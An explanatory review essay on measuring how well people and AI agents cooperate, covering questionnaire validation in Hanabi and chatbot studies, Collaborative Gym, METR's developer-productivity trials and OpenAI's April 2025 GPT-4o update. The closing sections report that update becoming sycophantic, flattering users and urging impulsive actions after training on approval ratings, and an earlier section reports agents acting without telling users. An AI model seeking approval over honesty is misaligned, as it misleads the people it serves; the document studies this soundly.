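In Biswas and colleagues' study, people said that the agents responded to them, although in one of the two kitchens the agents ignored most of what people offered. Such answers are hard to interpret when researchers have written the questionnaire items for a single experiment, or borrowed them from robotics, without checking what they measure. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), Christiane Attig and colleagues developed two questionnaires and checked what they measured by testing them on 409 people. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale concerns how a partner behaved in one interaction, and the Teaming Perception Scale concerns the sense of being a team with that partner.

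### From joint activity theory to questionnaire items

Joint activity theory describes what partners need when each one's actions depend on the other's. They need common ground, meaning knowledge and assumptions that they share. They also need to be able to predict each other, and to redirect each other when conditions change. In 2017, Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson listed eight traits of a good partner, human or artificial:

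- observability (it makes its state and intentions clear)
- monitorability (others can follow its progress and see problems coming)
- communicativeness (it is informative and suits its messages to the situation)
- self-assessment (it knows its limits)
- reliability (others can depend on it)
- directability (it responds to guidance)
- selectivity (it attends to what matters most)
- coordination (it manages the ways in which the partners depend on each other)

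Attig and colleagues turned these traits into 15 items in everyday language. Observability, for example, became "the agent could communicate its status to me" and "the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve". Every item begins with "I had the feeling that" because people often have to infer these traits. Answers range from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

Basing a questionnaire on a theory adds questions that a researcher might not think to ask, such as whether the partner can detect difficulties. But most of the eight traits describe what makes coordination possible, and an agent could have them while doing little of the work.

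The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items. It draws on evolutionary biology, which defines cooperation as accepting a disadvantage so that someone else benefits, and on philosophical accounts of shared action, in which partners support each other and put the joint goal first. Three items are about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), three are about the person's own contribution ("I supported the agent"), and three are about the partner's ("The agent supported me"). The researchers expect a sense of teamwork to develop over repeated interactions, but they think one interaction can be enough if the partners depend closely on each other.

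Both questionnaires also have a version for human partners, which replaces "the agent" with "the person".

### A card game, a chatbot and a trip planner

In the first study, 94 students each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent. Piers follows rules derived from human play. The learned agent used Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning method, and had trained by playing with Piers. The students filled in both questionnaires after each pair of games.

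The researchers expected people to rate human partners highest and the learned agent lowest, and earlier work supported this prediction. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, had found that most Rainbow agents trained with rule-based partners play well only with the partners they trained with, although one training partner led to a much more general policy. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had linked dominated moves to lower ratings. A pilot study by Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues (2024), in *More than Task Performance*, had suggested that people see the two kinds of agent differently.

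In the second study, 182 people recruited online corrected factual errors in short encyclopaedia articles with the help of a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini. Each person used four versions:

| Version | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Focused | Helped with the corrections and did nothing else |
| Augmented | Also gave sources for the corrections without being asked |
| Conflicted | Also simplified the text without being asked, which went against the user's goal |
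| Failed | Did not help with the corrections, but implied that it could correct spelling |

In the third study, 133 Tesla drivers answered questions about the car's trip planner, which chooses routes and charging stops. The researchers used only the cooperativity scale because they thought the planner had too little agency for a sense of teamwork to develop. They included the planner to see whether the scale still works for something closer to a tool.

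### Whether the items measure one thing

Averaging 15 answers into one number makes sense only if they mostly reflect the same thing. Factor analysis tests this by looking for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could produce the correlations between the answers. With one factor, the model for item i is

xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's answer to item i, and F is that person's underlying view of the partner. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the item reflects F, and eᵢ is everything specific to the item, including noise. If all the variables have a standard deviation of 1, items i and j should correlate at λᵢλⱼ, so items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. One factor is enough if these products match the correlations in the data.

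The researchers first ran an exploratory analysis, which does not fix the number of factors beforehand. In the Hanabi answers, only one factor was stronger than random data would produce, and it accounted for 47 to 55% of the variation. Most loadings were between 0.44 and 0.87. The exception was an item on whether the partner could recognise that the two players had different approaches. Its loading was 0.32 for human partners and 0.28 for Piers, but 0.60 for the learned agent. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, and they were least confident in this one, perhaps because it is hard to judge whether a partner recognised a difference in approach without having noticed one yourself.

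Attig and colleagues dropped the item and kept the other 14. They also cite the 14-item model's lower AIC, but this is not evidence for dropping that particular item. AIC values are comparable only between models of the same data, and removing any item would have lowered the AIC by a similar amount.

The 14 items have a mean Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 across the three studies. The formula given earlier converts this to an average correlation between items of about 0.49, almost the same as in Jha and colleagues' seven-item Overcooked questionnaire. The new scale is more reliable because it has twice as many items.

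Next came a confirmatory analysis, which tests a structure chosen in advance. One measure of how well the model fits is the comparative fit index:

CFI = 1 − (χ²_model − df_model) / (χ²_null − df_null)

χ² measures the mismatch between the model and the data, and df (degrees of freedom) is the mismatch to expect by chance if the model is correct. The null model assumes that the items are unrelated. A CFI of 1 is a perfect fit. Attig and colleagues accept 0.90, though a common stricter threshold is 0.95. The table also gives the RMSEA, which measures mismatch per degree of freedom. Lower values are better, and the researchers treat anything above 0.10 as unacceptable.

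| Partner or system | Alpha | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, human | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Hanabi, rule-based agent | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Hanabi, learned agent | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Chatbot, Focused | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Chatbot, Augmented | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Chatbot, Conflicted | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Chatbot, Failed | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Trip planner | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

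A one-factor model fits the answers about the Augmented chatbot poorly even though alpha is 0.90, so a high alpha does not show that a scale measures a single thing. Ratings of the different traits may have diverged for this chatbot because it offered sources that nobody had requested. A user could find that informative and still feel that the chatbot was hard to predict or direct. The researchers could check this by looking at which pairs of items have correlations that the model predicts badly.

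The CFIs, 0.95 for the Failed chatbot and 0.80 for the Augmented one, also exaggerate the difference in fit. The CFI measures how much a model improves on the null model, and there is more room for improvement when the items are strongly correlated. The average correlation was about 0.63 for Failed and 0.39 for Augmented. Calculating from the published figures gives a mismatch beyond chance of about 140 for Failed and 200 for Augmented, so Augmented still fits worse.

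The trip planner's alpha of 0.91 is another reason for caution. Drivers answered consistently about a system that the researchers say has no salient agency. The scale may be useful for tools as well as partners, but people can also answer consistently because they like or dislike a product.

### How people rated their Hanabi partners

The table gives mean ratings from 1 to 6.

| Scale or subscale | Human | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
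|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming: own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Teaming: partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: all nine items | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

(The published cooperativity means seem to include the dropped item. Without it, the rule-based agent's mean would be 3.8.)

All three differences in perceived cooperativity were significant. Attig and colleagues report their sizes as Cohen's d, a difference in means divided by a standard deviation. Cohen's d was 1.22 between the two agents, 1.23 between the human and the learned agent, and 0.23 between the human and the rule-based agent. The researchers appear to have used the standard deviation of the differences between each person's ratings of two partners. Using the standard deviation of the ratings themselves, as in studies where different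 people rate each agent, would give roughly 1.5, 1.9 and 0.4.

Partner type accounted for about 40% of the variation in cooperativity ratings, mostly because the learned agent was rated very low. Between the human and the rule-based agent alone, partner type would account for 3 or 4%. The scale can clearly distinguish a poor partner from a decent one, but single questions in the Overcooked studies could also do that.

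The smaller difference varied from item to item. People rated their human partners and the rule-based agent as equally predictable (3.7 for both). The largest gap was in ratings of whether the partner could detect difficulties on the way to the goal, where human partners averaged 4.2 and the agent 3.4. With 94 people, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that designers could use such profiles to find out which traits an agent lacks. This fits poorly with the claim that all the items measure one thing, since the individual scores would then add little to the average. About half of the variation is specific to individual items, but some of that is noise, and a trait such as predictability has only one clear item. A profile can suggest which traits to examine, but it needs to be checked against the agent's behaviour.

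### Unrequested help from a chatbot

In *Understanding successful human–AI teaming*, Attig, Winzer and colleagues (2026) measured perceived cooperation, warmth, competence, traceability, usefulness and trustworthiness for the four chatbots. People viewed the Augmented chatbot more favourably than the other three. The researchers conclude that people welcome autonomy in an AI system only if it does not undermine their own goals.

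The comparison between Augmented and Conflicted supports this, because both did something the user had not requested. But Augmented also supplied sources, which are useful to someone checking facts, so people may have been rating a better product rather than a more cooperative partner. Another version could provide the same sources only on request. If people still preferred Augmented, that would show that the initiative itself mattered to them.

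All six measures concern perceptions, so they cannot show whether people corrected more errors with the Augmented chatbot.

### Rating one's own contribution

The weakest part of the teaming scale is the three-item subscale on the person's own contribution. Its alpha in Hanabi was 0.40 for human partners, 0.50 for the rule-based agent and 0.37 for the learned agent. An alpha of 0.37 implies an average correlation of 0.16 between items. The corresponding correlation for the team subscale is about 0.75.

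One item is about setting aside one's own goals for the partner, which hardly applies in a game where both players have the same goal. People rated another item, "I supported the agent", and its human version about 5 out of 6 on average regardless of the partner, so there is little variation to correlate with other measures.

People's ratings of their own contribution stayed between 4.5 and 4.7 with all three partners, while their ratings of the team and the partner were about two points lower for the learned agent than for humans. Attig and colleagues suspect that people were reporting a flattering and fairly stable view of themselves. The own-contribution subscale was more internally consistent for the chatbots than for Hanabi, with alphas from 0.57 to 0.78. The researchers suggest this is because chatbot users could choose how much effort to put in, whereas Hanabi players have to cooperate.

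People who thought the learned agent less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (a correlation of −0.36). They may have been taking credit and blaming the agent for the result. But some may really have done more because the agent did less, which a shared score hides. The game records could help distinguish these explanations by showing how many successful plays each player made and how many of those relied on the other's hints.

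Hoffman's subscale on the robot's relative contribution was similarly unreliable, so neither questionnaire yet reliably measures who people think did the work.

This subscale's low sensitivity also affects the overall teaming score. Human partners scored 1.9 points higher than the learned agent on the team subscale and 2.0 points higher on the partner subscale, but only 1.2 points higher overall. The overall difference between human partners and the rule-based agent was not significant (t = 1.94). Human partners scored 0.3 points higher on the team subscale and 0.5 points higher on the partner subscale, but people rated their own contribution 0.2 points higher with the rule-based agent, which partly offset this. Attig and colleagues recommend reporting the three subscales separately, which avoids this problem.

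The division into three subscales is uncertain. In Hanabi, the answers mostly formed three different groups: items about the team and the partner's contribution, items about supporting the partner, and items about setting goals aside. A model with these groups fitted the answers about human partners better than the theoretical division did (CFI 0.97 against 0.91), though the groups were derived from the same data. The theoretical division did better with the chatbots, and the researchers kept it.

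### Cooperativity, competence or a general impression

Perceived cooperativity correlated with perceived competence at 0.74 on average, and at 0.84 for human partners. It also correlated with how transparent and predictable the system seemed (0.68), with trustworthiness (0.66) and with warmth (0.57). (Warmth and competence are the two dimensions used in the Coins study.)

Some overlap is reasonable, since a partner who cannot do the task is unlikely to detect difficulties or solve problems. If the competence scale has a reliability of 0.9, about 60% of the variation in cooperativity ratings is shared with competence and about 7% is noise. The remaining variation, roughly a third, is consistent but separate from competence. The study does not test whether this third predicts anything, such as which partner people would keep.

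In the Coins experiments, perceived warmth predicted people's choices better than perceived competence did. A questionnaire closer to competence than to warmth may therefore predict poorly which partners people want, at least when the players' interests conflict.

Another possibility is a halo effect. A player who has just had a good game may call the partner dependable, informative and competent without judging each quality separately. The researchers calculated the correlations within each partner type, so the low ratings of the learned agent cannot have produced them. But games with the same agent still varied, and a good or bad result could raise or lower all of a player's answers together.

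A general habit of agreeing with statements seems less important. People with that habit would rate every partner highly, so ratings of one partner would correlate with the same people's ratings of another. The published means, standard deviations and t-values imply that these correlations were close to zero in Hanabi. So whatever made the answers agree was mostly specific to a partner or to the games played with them.

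On average, the measures that Attig and colleagues predicted would correlate most strongly with cooperativity did so, but the support for their predictions is weaker than the averages suggest. They expected a stronger correlation for trustworthiness than for acceptance of the system. Among the Tesla drivers, the only group who answered both questionnaires, the correlation was 0.57 for trustworthiness and 0.64 for acceptance. They also expected a weaker correlation with usefulness and found one of 0.53, but the usefulness scale had an alpha of only about 0.7, and noise lowers correlations. Correcting for the noise in both scales gives about 0.66.

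The two new questionnaires also overlap with each other. In Hanabi, cooperativity correlated with the team subscale at 0.76 to 0.83, or about 0.84 to 0.91 after correcting for noise. People played only two games with each partner, so the two scores had little chance to diverge. A long partnership could build a strong sense of teamwork that lasts through one bad session, but none of the studies ran long enough to test this.

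The researchers suggest collecting the different ratings at different times, so that a passing mood does not influence them all. This would not remove the effect of a lasting general impression. A stronger test would compare people's ratings with their behaviour. During a game of Hanabi, for example, an experimenter could occasionally ask players to guess the agent's next move. If people who guessed well also rated the agent as predictable, even after allowing for how competent they found it, the predictability item would be measuring more than a general impression.

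### Knowing who the partner was

After the two games, but before the questionnaires, the researchers told the Hanabi players whether their partner was a person or an artificial agent. Knowing this could affect their answers but not how they had played.

The difference between human partners and the rule-based agent is small enough that the disclosure could explain all of it. The disclosure could also have hidden a larger difference. Some people may rate a partner lower on learning that it was a machine, as the lower trust in AI partners in Samson and Zaleśkiewicz's experiment would suggest, while others may be impressed that a machine played so well. The 1.7-point gap between human partners and the learned agent is probably too large for the disclosure alone to explain.

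The comparison between the two agents is more reliable, because participants knew that both were artificial when they rated them. It also matters most to someone choosing between agents.

Delaying the disclosure would not have been enough to hide whether the partner was an agent or a person, because the questionnaires refer to "the agent" or "the person". Using "my partner" throughout would avoid this. Researchers could then measure the effect of knowing by telling half of the participants before the questionnaire and the other half afterwards.

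### Whether the items work alike for people and machines

Even with neutral wording, a mean of 4.1 for people and 3.7 for an agent are comparable only if the items work in the same way for both. The one-factor model becomes

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢF + eᵢ

The intercept τᵢ is the expected answer from someone whose underlying view F is zero. If τᵢ or λᵢ differs between partner types, average answers can differ even when people see the partners as equally cooperative.

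Suppose people expect little from machines and give an agent 4 for keeping them informed, but would give a person 3 for the same behaviour. The intercept for that item is then a point higher for agents. A one-point shift on five of the 14 items changes the overall mean by 0.36, about as much as the difference between human partners and the rule-based agent. To produce the 1.3-point difference between the two agents, the shift would have to average more than a point across all 14 items, which is implausible.

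Researchers test this property, called measurement invariance, in steps. They first check that the same items belong together for every partner type. Then they force the loadings to be equal across partner types and see whether the model fits noticeably worse. Finally, they do the same with the intercepts. Researchers can compare mean scores between partner types only if the questionnaire passes all three steps.

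Attig and colleagues fitted the model separately for each partner type, which addresses only the first step. They report no test of equal loadings or intercepts. The item they dropped clearly had unequal loadings, and the item on predictability may have the same problem. Its correlation with the rest of the scale was 0.71 for the rule-based agent but 0.45 for the learned one, although one gap of this size among 14 items could be chance. A test with 94 people would be imprecise, but it could still detect large differences.

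### Ratings without game scores

The researchers do not report how the Hanabi ratings related to the game scores. They say future studies should compare the scales with task performance and error rates.

The low ratings of the learned agent are ambiguous without the scores. Ratings can differ without a clear difference in score, as they did in the 2021 study by Siu and colleagues. But the learned agent here may have played worse with people, as Attig and colleagues would expect of an agent trained with a single partner. If so, the questionnaires may have added no information beyond what the scores would have provided.

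Comparing ratings and scores separately for each partner type would help, but with only two games per partner, the scores would be noisy, so even a scale that mainly measured success might correlate only modestly with them. A better test would use two agents that score equally with people but cooperate differently, such as one that gives timely hints and one that relies on its own safe plays.

Such a test also needs a measure of cooperation that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Wollstadt, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth have applied one based on information theory to games between rule-based Hanabi agents, and two of them also helped develop the questionnaires. If the measure also works for games with people, the questionnaire team could calculate it for the Hanabi games in their own study. If people gave higher ratings in games where the measure was higher, even when the game scores were equal,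 that would be evidence that the cooperativity scale measures more than how well the game went.

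## Language-model agents at work with people

The rules of Hanabi and Overcooked determine what counts as a good result, but the quality of a travel plan depends partly on what the traveller wanted. Someone has to judge the plan, and often the same person also judges the agent. Unless the researchers find something else to measure, they are then comparing two opinions rather than a score and an opinion.

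### A shared document instead of a game

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) is a platform where a person works alongside a language-model agent. It supports three tasks: planning a trip, writing the "related work" section of a research paper, which surveys earlier studies, and answering questions about tables of data.

The person and the agent can both edit the shared document and use tools such as a search engine or a notebook that runs code, without waiting for a turn. The platform notifies the agent when the shared workspace changes, when the person sends a message, or when nothing has happened for a while. The agent then decides whether to work on the task, send a message or wait.

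Shao and colleagues measure the result by delivery rate, the share of sessions that end with something in the document, and by task performance, a score from 0 to 1 for its quality. They measure the process by the person's overall satisfaction with the collaboration, from 1 to 5, and by initiative entropy, which describes how evenly the partners took the initiative.

Initiative entropy applies the formula for action entropy from the 2025 Hanabi study to each partner's share of the messages that propose a next step, give concrete information or ask a concrete question. It is 1 if the shares are equal and 0 if one partner sends all the messages of this kind. In a session about a trip to London, the agent sent five such messages and the user sent six, so the entropy was 0.994.

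The entropy does not show who was in charge, since an agent that directs everything gets the same value as one that only follows orders. Repeated messages can also raise it. In the London session, the agent announced its draft itinerary twice in nearly the same words, and both messages counted. Another language model labelled which messages showed initiative, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of two human annotators (average kappa of 0.425).

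### Ratings of the result and of the process

Ninety-nine people took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each task, with an agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers looked for people who needed the work done or had relevant expertise. Afterwards, participants rated the result and their satisfaction, and compared the result with one that a fully autonomous agent had produced from the original request.

| | Travel plan | Related work | Data analysis |
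|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the result (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.02 | 4.02 |
| Satisfaction with the collaboration (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| Preferred the joint result | 86% | 66% | 74% |
| 95% interval for that share | 76–96% | 53–79% | 62–86% |
| Initiative entropy | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

(The published ratings of the result run from 0 to 1. They fit 50 whole-number answers if the researchers divided the ratings by five, so the table multiplies them by five.)

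The average ratings of the result and the process differ by at most 0.16 points on any task. Good collaboration may produce good results, or people who liked the result may have rated the process generously. The wording of the satisfaction scale probably contributed too, because each answer describes both how well the agent communicated and how helpful it was. Someone whose agent communicated badly but produced an excellent plan had no suitable answer. The two ratings may also have differed more in individual sessions than in the three averages.

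The preference for the joint result is good evidence that the person's involvement improved on automation, but the reason is less clear. The autonomous agent had only the original request, while the pair also had everything the person said or changed later. People could probably recognise the document they had helped to write, and may have favoured it for that reason. Shao and colleagues did not include people working alone, so the comparison cannot show how much the agent helped people.

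In the related-work task, about two-thirds of people preferred the joint result, even though average satisfaction was close to neutral. Shao and colleagues explain that these users often had expertise and strong views about how to organise the papers, so they had to guide the agent step by step. Direct work in the shared workspace made up 32% of their actions, compared with 21% in data analysis. People may therefore prefer the result of working with an agent even when they find the work tiresome.

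People also made up for the agent's failures, as they do in Overcooked. Every session with a person produced a document, which the researchers attribute to people making sure the task got done. When GPT-4o played the user, with a limit of 30 steps, the same agent delivered only 74% of travel plans.

The quality scores from these simulations leave out undelivered work, which affects the comparison with autonomous agents. On travel plans, with both agents running on GPT-4o, the collaborative agent averaged 0.667 and the autonomous one 0.591. If every missing plan counts as zero, the averages become 0.49 and 0.52, and the order reverses. The order also reverses in data analysis, but not in the related-work task.

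A smaller experiment kept the agent the same and changed only how people interacted with it. Twenty professionals per task worked with the agent once taking turns and once without turns. Satisfaction was higher without turns, at 3.95 against 3.55 for travel planning and 4.25 against 3.55 for data analysis. One participant explained that the agent "started working like a real teammate". Ratings of the results rose by only 0.15 and 0.10 points on the same five-point scale, so here satisfaction does seem to add information that ratings of the results don't provide.

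However, everyone used the version with turns first. By the second session, they knew the agent and the software better, and they had just used the version without turns when they gave their preference. In each task, 14 of the 20 participants (70%) preferred working without turns, a result that chance alone would produce fairly often. Reversing the order for half of the participants would have removed most of the doubt.

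### Failures in the session records

The researchers also read the records of all 150 sessions and classified what went wrong. They found communication failures in 65% of sessions and failures of situational awareness, such as ignoring what had happened earlier in the session, in 40%. The most common single problem, found in 33% of sessions, was that the agent gave no progress updates or did not say when it had finished. In 29% it acted without telling the user or checking first, and in 27% it repeated or skipped actions because it had no plan.

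These percentages come from the researchers' descriptions, so they measure how often a problem occurred but not how much it bothered the user. Some also depend on the software. Shao and colleagues point out that fewer users would wonder what the agent was doing if the interface displayed its actions. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The categories will probably stay useful for longer, and most of them could not arise in Overcooked, where players see every move their partner makes and cannot send messages.

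*Kolab* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together on long workflows, divides each workflow into steps. One of its prompts has a rater, apparently a language model, read the chat from a single step and rate the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5, so a low rating can be traced to that step. But the rater has to combine seven considerations into one number, including whether the agent adapted to corrections, saved effort and left the person in control. A rater who sees only the chat also has to guess how the user felt.

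Asking people separate questions can reveal differences that are lost in a single score. *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026) compared Google Search with two assistants built on language models, using separate questionnaires on workload, collaboration and the agent. People reported less effort with both assistants, but their ratings of their own performance and frustration did not differ significantly. With only a satisfaction rating, researchers could easily have mistaken the reduced effort for better work.

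Satisfaction can also make people more confident than they should be. In *InterDeepResearch* (2026), people used a system that let them watch an agent's research and intervene, and they rated their satisfaction with the collaboration 4.33 out of 5 on average. One user said the trust they built while working with the agent made them confident that the final report was truthful. Watching the agent work may justify some confidence, especially if the user checked sources along the way. But the report's accuracy depends on the sources, and a pleasant session can raise trust without making the report more accurate.

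### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers measured how long programming tasks took with and without AI, and compared the results with what people believed about the AI tools. They did not ask whether the tools were good partners, so the trial is relevant here only for what it shows about self-report.

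The 16 developers had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

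Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the model

log T = α + β·AI + δ log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the coin toss allowed AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast without AI. Including F allows for some tasks being harder than others. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, which came to +19%. The raw averages differed by 34%, partly because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder.

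| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. Someone who believed AI had saved 20% of the time would conclude that the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it.

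The developers also reported their own completion times, so Becker and colleagues checked them against screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the developers' figures. The developers could evidently report how long they had worked, but they misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which they never observed.

Questionnaires about agents mix these two kinds of question. "The agent frequently got in my way" is about events that the player saw. To answer "The agent is contributing to the success of the team", the player must also, in effect, judge how the team would have done with a less helpful partner. The trial gives more reason to doubt answers to the second item than to the first, though people can also misremember events.

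The developers may have confused ease with speed. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests that they got something from it, possibly less tiring work, even if it took longer. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said in an interview for Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured.

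### What METR found later

The 19% figure applies to early 2025 and to experts who knew their projects extremely well. METR began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider its data unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do so.

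METR's raw estimates were an 18% reduction in time for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and a 4% reduction for the new ones, from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. Between 30% and 50% of developers also said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI would probably have saved the most time on these tasks, so the true savings may well have been larger. METR thinks developers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than those in the first trial, but treats the data as very weak evidence of how much faster.

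This leaves open whether developers still overestimate the benefit. If AI now saves them much time, the belief that was wrong in early 2025 could be roughly right. The question has also become harder to answer, because the people who value AI most are the least willing to join an experiment that takes it away.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, they reported median gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A person can honestly report a large gain in speed on a task that was hardly worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard that the project did not need. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their answers more realistic or just more cautious.

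Seven people in the survey claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Two cases are too few to correct the other answers, but checking a sample of claims against finished work is a good way to test a survey.

METR's more recent pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), did not require anyone to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Researchers could also use this design to study cooperation by asking both groups to rate their model and checking whether the ratings reflected the difference. However, the design measures the advantage of one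 model over another, so it cannot show what either adds to a person working alone.

### When approval becomes the training target

In METR's trial, mistaken beliefs affected at most how 16 people chose to work, but a company that trains a model on its users' opinions can build their mistakes into the model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

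OpenAI trains such models partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A simplified version of the combined reward is

R = (1 − w)P + wU

where P is the score from the other signals, such as whether the answer is correct, U is the expected approval from users, and w is the weight on approval. Suppose someone asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. The scores in the table are invented.

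| Response | P | U | R if w = 0.3 | R if w = 0.4 | R if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 narrows the gap, but honesty still earns a higher reward. Above about 0.43, the praise earns more, so training favours it. This threshold may explain why OpenAI did not anticipate the problem. It had made several changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial individually. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

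This explanation is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company presents it as provisional. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal, and again without each of the other changes, would show how much each contributed.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are still useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But training a model to maximise approval can teach it to agree with people instead of helping them, because agreeing is often easier. Developers who rewarded Hanabi agents for behaviour that predicts good ratings would run a similar risk. A language model can seek approval more directly, because it can address the person who gives the rating.

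The timing of the feedback makes this worse. People usually press the button soon after reading a response, before they have acted on it, so they can give a thumbs-up to bad advice and later regret it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when the harm becomes obvious. But waiting does not correct every mistaken impression, since the developers in METR's study still wrongly thought AI had saved them time after they had used it for many hours.

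Users do not always want flattery. In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026), people who worked with language-model agents rated them as helpful and responsive, but asked in their comments for less excessive praise. A company that collected only the ratings would have missed this complaint.

### The testers who thought something was off

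Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people. The users seemed to like it. The company's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two responses people prefer, and by how they use the product. The update had been trained partly on those ratings, so good ratings in the test showed that the training had worked as intended, but not whether the responses people approved of still helped them. To find that out, OpenAI needed a measure not used in training, such as whether the advice was sound.

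Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable results from users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The decision was harder to make than it looks in hindsight. A few testers' vague unease is weak evidence against consistent results from a larger group, and testers may often feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine. OpenAI describes one case in which the testers were right, which is not enough to estimate how reliable such warnings are. But waiting would only have delayed a modest update, while releasing it exposed a very large number of people to a model that encouraged bad decisions. OpenAI could also have used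 the delay to find out what the testers had noticed.

The company has since said that it will block a release if qualitative signals point to a problem with the model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy. Such a test could have two users ask the same question while hinting at opposite opinions, and check whether the model agrees with both. Testers' warnings are easier to act on if they save the exchanges that bothered them, because a colleague can turn a specific exchange into such a test much more easily than a feeling that something is off.
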